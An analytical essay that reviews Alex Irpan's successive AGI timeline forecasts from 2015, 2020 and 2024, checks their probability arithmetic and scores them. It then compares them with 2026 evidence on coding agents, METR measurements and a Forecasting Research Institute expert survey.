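The biggest change for Irpan between 2015 and 2020 was that he began to see how someone might build AGI. In 2015 he saw no meaningful progress on any of the problems he associated with human-level intelligence. By 2020 he still saw many gaps, but he could describe a possible route to AGI, "assuming you get lucky". Researchers would scale up existing models, companies would sell useful products based on them, and the revenue would pay for more hardware.

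Not knowing how to build AGI is a reason to expect a long wait. Someone has to find the missing ideas, and if each depends on the one before, the waiting times add up. If AGI needs three new ideas in sequence, and each takes ten years on average with the same chance of appearing in any year, the median wait is about 27 years, not far from Irpan's 35. But there is a 10% chance that all three arrive within 11 years, and a 90% chance that they arrive within 53. So not knowing how to build AGI can support a median around 2050, but it would put the 10% date in 2026 rather than 2045.

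Seeing no route to AGI is weak evidence that it is far away, because a route may become visible only shortly before someone completes it. Irpan's examples were Rémi Coulom's prediction about Go and the physicist Enrico Fermi's view, only a few years before he worked on the Manhattan Project, that a nuclear chain reaction was very likely impossible. For example, researchers might see no route 95% of the time when AGI is 35 years away, and 60% of the time when it is ten years away. Someone who started with even odds between the two dates and then saw no route should raise the probability of the later date only to about 61%.

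Examples like Fermi's come from technologies that did arrive, and people rarely tell stories about the ones that nobody knew how to build and nobody ever built. Such examples show that a technology can arrive early even when people can't see a route to it, but they don't make an early date likely. Irpan's view of the field was also limited, since he had done only about a year of research. Still, he was probably right that there was little to see in 2015, because the Transformer, the design his 2020 route relied on, was two years away.

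## How the forecast was revised and how it stands in 2026

Irpan revised the forecast in August 2020 and again in January 2024. Each time he brought the early dates forward and left the 90% date at 2070.

| Forecast made in | 10% date | 25% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | not given | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | not given | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |

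The revisions also removed most of the original forecast's sudden jump in the annual chance of AGI arriving. If that chance is constant within each period, the 2015 dates imply that it rises thirtyfold in 2045. The 2020 dates imply an eightfold rise, from 0.7% a year until 2035 to 5.7% a year for the next ten years. In the 2024 version, the annual chance climbs gradually, from 2.1% before 2028 to 2.6%, then 4.0%, then 6.2% after 2045.

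### The 2020 revision

Part of Irpan's 2020 revision was a wider range, which he adopted because the pace of research had surprised him. Unsupervised learning had improved much faster than he expected, and deep reinforcement learning a little faster. Transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned on one task to learn another more quickly, had improved more slowly than he expected.

Irpan moved the range earlier because of better tools, a larger role for compute and less need for labeled data. He also cited surprises in both directions, but those explain only a wider range, not an earlier one. Keeping the 10% date at 2045 and moving the 90% date to 2080 would have widened it just as much.

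He had already changed his estimates when people began experimenting with GPT-3. He was most interested in demonstrations of the model writing code. In one, a user described a page layout in plain English and got working code back. He thought that if such tools became five times better, they could make routine programming much more productive. They might also speed up AI research. Programs that search automatically for better models can only explore options that someone has coded, so faster coding would give them more to explore.

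One reader objected that the new forecast still had a strange shape, with 10% of the probability in the first fifteen years and 40% in the next ten. The reader thought the chance of AGI by 2035 should be substantially higher. The shape implies a fairly confident view of when progress will speed up, even though Irpan begins the post by admitting to overconfidence.

Irpan had reasons for caution, though. Transfer learning had progressed slowly, he worried that unsupervised learning might work well only for language, and he did not think GPT-3 alone justified a radical change. These are good reasons to keep the early probability low, but they do not explain why it should rise so steeply after 2035.

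### Imagining that AGI is near

The 2020 post also contains an exercise that Irpan called "Trying Hard To Say No". The forecaster assumes that AGI will arrive soon, works out the most plausible way it could have happened, and judges how believable that story is. Irpan thought this was more useful than listing reasons why AGI can't happen, because there are plenty of those and most do not address the best case for an early date.

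His own story went roughly as follows:

1. AGI needs few new ideas, because there is no time for the field to change direction. Most progress comes from scaling up existing models, which takes a lot of money.
2. Someone builds a product on a model at least as large as GPT-3, and it raises productivity as much as early spreadsheets did.
3. Businesses pay enough to cover the cost of training and running the model. The profits and new investment buy more hardware, and researchers use the spare capacity to train larger models.
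4. The larger models learn from images and sound as well as text, and new abilities keep emerging.
5. Researchers in many fields adopt the same few methods, so an advance in one field helps the others.

The third step had a precedent. In 2013 Google realised that its growing use of neural networks could force it to double its number of data centres, so it developed its own chip, the TPU.

Irpan concluded that the number of things that had to go right made the story "unlikely, but still a possibility worth taking seriously". Some steps make others more likely, since a profitable product also pays for experiments with images and for better chips. Multiplying the separate chances therefore makes the whole story look less likely than it is. Three steps with a 50% chance each would all happen one time in eight if they were independent, but more often if one made the others more likely.

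In 2024 Irpan wrote that "everything I thought was unlikely came true". ChatGPT had gone viral, competitors had followed, and investors were spending billions on hardware and staff. Models could handle images and sound, and most of the field had converged on one design. His verdict is a little generous, because the third step came true only in a weaker form. Irpan said that ChatGPT improved productivity enough for people to pay for it, but not hugely. He guessed that most AI services could make a profit but were running at a loss in order to grow. So investors were funding much of the hardware in the hope of future profits.

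Given that verdict, his forecast moved surprisingly little. He raised his probability of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25%. If AGI could arrive by then only after these steps had happened, learning that they had happened should divide his old probability by the chance he had given them. An increase to 25% fits if he had thought the steps 40% likely. If he had thought them 20% likely, his new figure should have been 50%.

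### The 2024 revision

In 2024, Irpan changed only the early part of his forecast. In effect, he moved 15 of the 40 percentage points he had given to 2035–2045 to the years before 2035.

Irpan explained that the timing of AGI depended on whether scaling was enough. If it was, AGI would not take very long. If it wasn't, the field would need very different ideas, which would take a while to find. Evidence for scaling therefore made an early arrival more likely but did little to shorten the wait if scaling failed.

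The numbers fit this explanation only loosely. If AGI comes either soon or much later, its annual chance of arriving should start high and then fall once scaling has had time to work, but in Irpan's forecast it rises throughout. He also thought the evidence favoured the scaling hypothesis, yet gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2035. These views are consistent if "not very long" means something like twenty years.

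Irpan had also overestimated how hard it would be to make a model like GPT-3 useful. In 2020 he guessed that giving a next-word predictor any sense of intent would be extremely difficult, but training on examples of instructions turned out to be enough.

He then repeated the exercise, this time assuming that revenue from products would fund larger models, and asked what could make scaling fail. His main concern was data. Programs that play against themselves can use compute to generate data, but this had worked only in game-like settings with a clear score, quick restarts and at most a few hundred different objects. He thought language models might now be able to do something similar with text, but was unsure how long that would take.

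People who read drafts of the post mostly disagreed with him, each for a different reason. One objection was that recent progress had come from combining existing ideas in new ways, and would slow down as untried combinations ran out. Irpan agreed that fewer were left than in 2020, but pointed out that nobody can predict when the next batch will appear. Another objection was that training ever larger models might become too difficult. Meta's OPT, a large language model, had not lived up to expectations, and its team had published a long log of problems. Irpan thought such difficulties were unlikely to stop progress, given the history of projects such as the Apollo programme, but admitted that he had no specific argument against the objection.

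In his August post *nine years*, Irpan (2024) announced that he had switched his career to AI safety. The switch is weak evidence about his dates, since he already supported such research in 2016. His January 2024 estimates are now almost three years old, and he may well have changed them.

### Scoring the forecasts

Linear interpolation gives the probability that each forecast assigned to AGI arriving by the end of 2030. The 2024 forecast, for example, gives 10% by 2028 and 15 more points over the next seven years, so the chance by 2030 is 10 + (2 × 15/7), or about 14%.

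| Forecast | AGI by end of 2026 | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2030, if none by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.7% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 4.0% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| 2024 | 6.0% | 14.3% | 8.8% |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AGI arrives by 2030, the three forecasts score 0.90, 0.87 and 0.73, all much worse than the 0.25 that even odds would score. If it doesn't, they score 0.003, 0.004 and 0.020. The revisions would therefore improve the score a lot if AGI arrives by 2030 and worsen it only slightly if it doesn't.

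Irpan moved further than the comparison between 5% and 14% suggests, because part of the original 5% covered eight years that had since passed without AGI. Someone who still held the 2015 forecast at the start of 2024 would have given AGI a 2.4% chance of arriving by 2030, about a sixth of Irpan's 14%.

AGI in Irpan's sense has not arrived as of December 2026, but this barely tests his 2015 forecast, which gave that outcome about a 96% chance. His 2020 forecast also gave it 96%, and his 2024 forecast 94%. Even the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose 10% date was much earlier than Irpan's, gave it about 87%. Someone who started out thinking their forecast and Irpan's were equally likely to be right would now favour Irpan's by only 53% to 47%.

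### Evidence and forecasts from 2026

AI's current abilities are much more informative than the fact that AGI has not arrived. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents, AI programs that carry out programming tasks on their own, are speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

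If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, agents would complete 95% of tasks in both groups by about mid-2028. But two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and the tasks all come from one line of work at one company. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

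The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said this was at least most of a decade away. Part of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI. In 2020 Irpan had imagined a huge productivity boost as one step towards AGI. ChatGPT had not provided one by 2024, but AI now seems to be doing so, at least for AI research.

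Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a famous Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics reply that AI is good at answering questions people have already posed, but has shown little ability to come up with important new ones. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because a lab mostly wants a method that works and does not need a theory of why. One of Patel's examples is the Transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented two years earlier, in 2015, the year of Irpan's forecast.

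Others doubt that AI research can speed itself up so much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about AI. They disagreed about whether better AI could keep finding better methods if compute and data stayed about the same. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that this would cause an explosion of progress within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040, five years earlier than the 2045 median Irpan gave in 2024, although automating everything is presumably harder than reaching 95%.

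A broader panel gives later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050, with the experts giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

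Irpan's percentages include the possibility that AGI never arrives, so a fair comparison means multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8.

| By end of | Experts in 2026 | 2015 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 8% | 35% |
| 2050 | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 2065 | 60% | 80% | 82% |

By this rough calculation, the experts' probability reaches 50% around 2057, seven years after Irpan's original median. They consider AGI more than twice as likely to arrive before 2040 as Irpan did in 2015, but they also assign much more probability to a very long wait.

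The experts may have been too cautious about the near future. They also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Opinion has also swung back and forth, so any single month's forecasts partly reflect the mood at the time. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models, many people came to expect AGI soon, but by late 2025 they expected it even later than before, according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. An update to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes many experts again predicting very rapid progress in early 2026.

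These forecasts also concern different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's question is easier to satisfy than Irpan's definition in one respect, because it leaves out physical work. But it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Irpan required only that AI match people, and set no limit on price. The panel must also agree that AGI has arrived, which could add a delay.

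Patel's standard of the best experts in every field is higher than Irpan's for intellectual work, but it does not clearly cover manual jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) denies that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack some basic learning abilities. Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Many manual jobs are much harder than that, so AI could outperform the best scientists in 2030 and still fall short of the AGI Irpan forecast.
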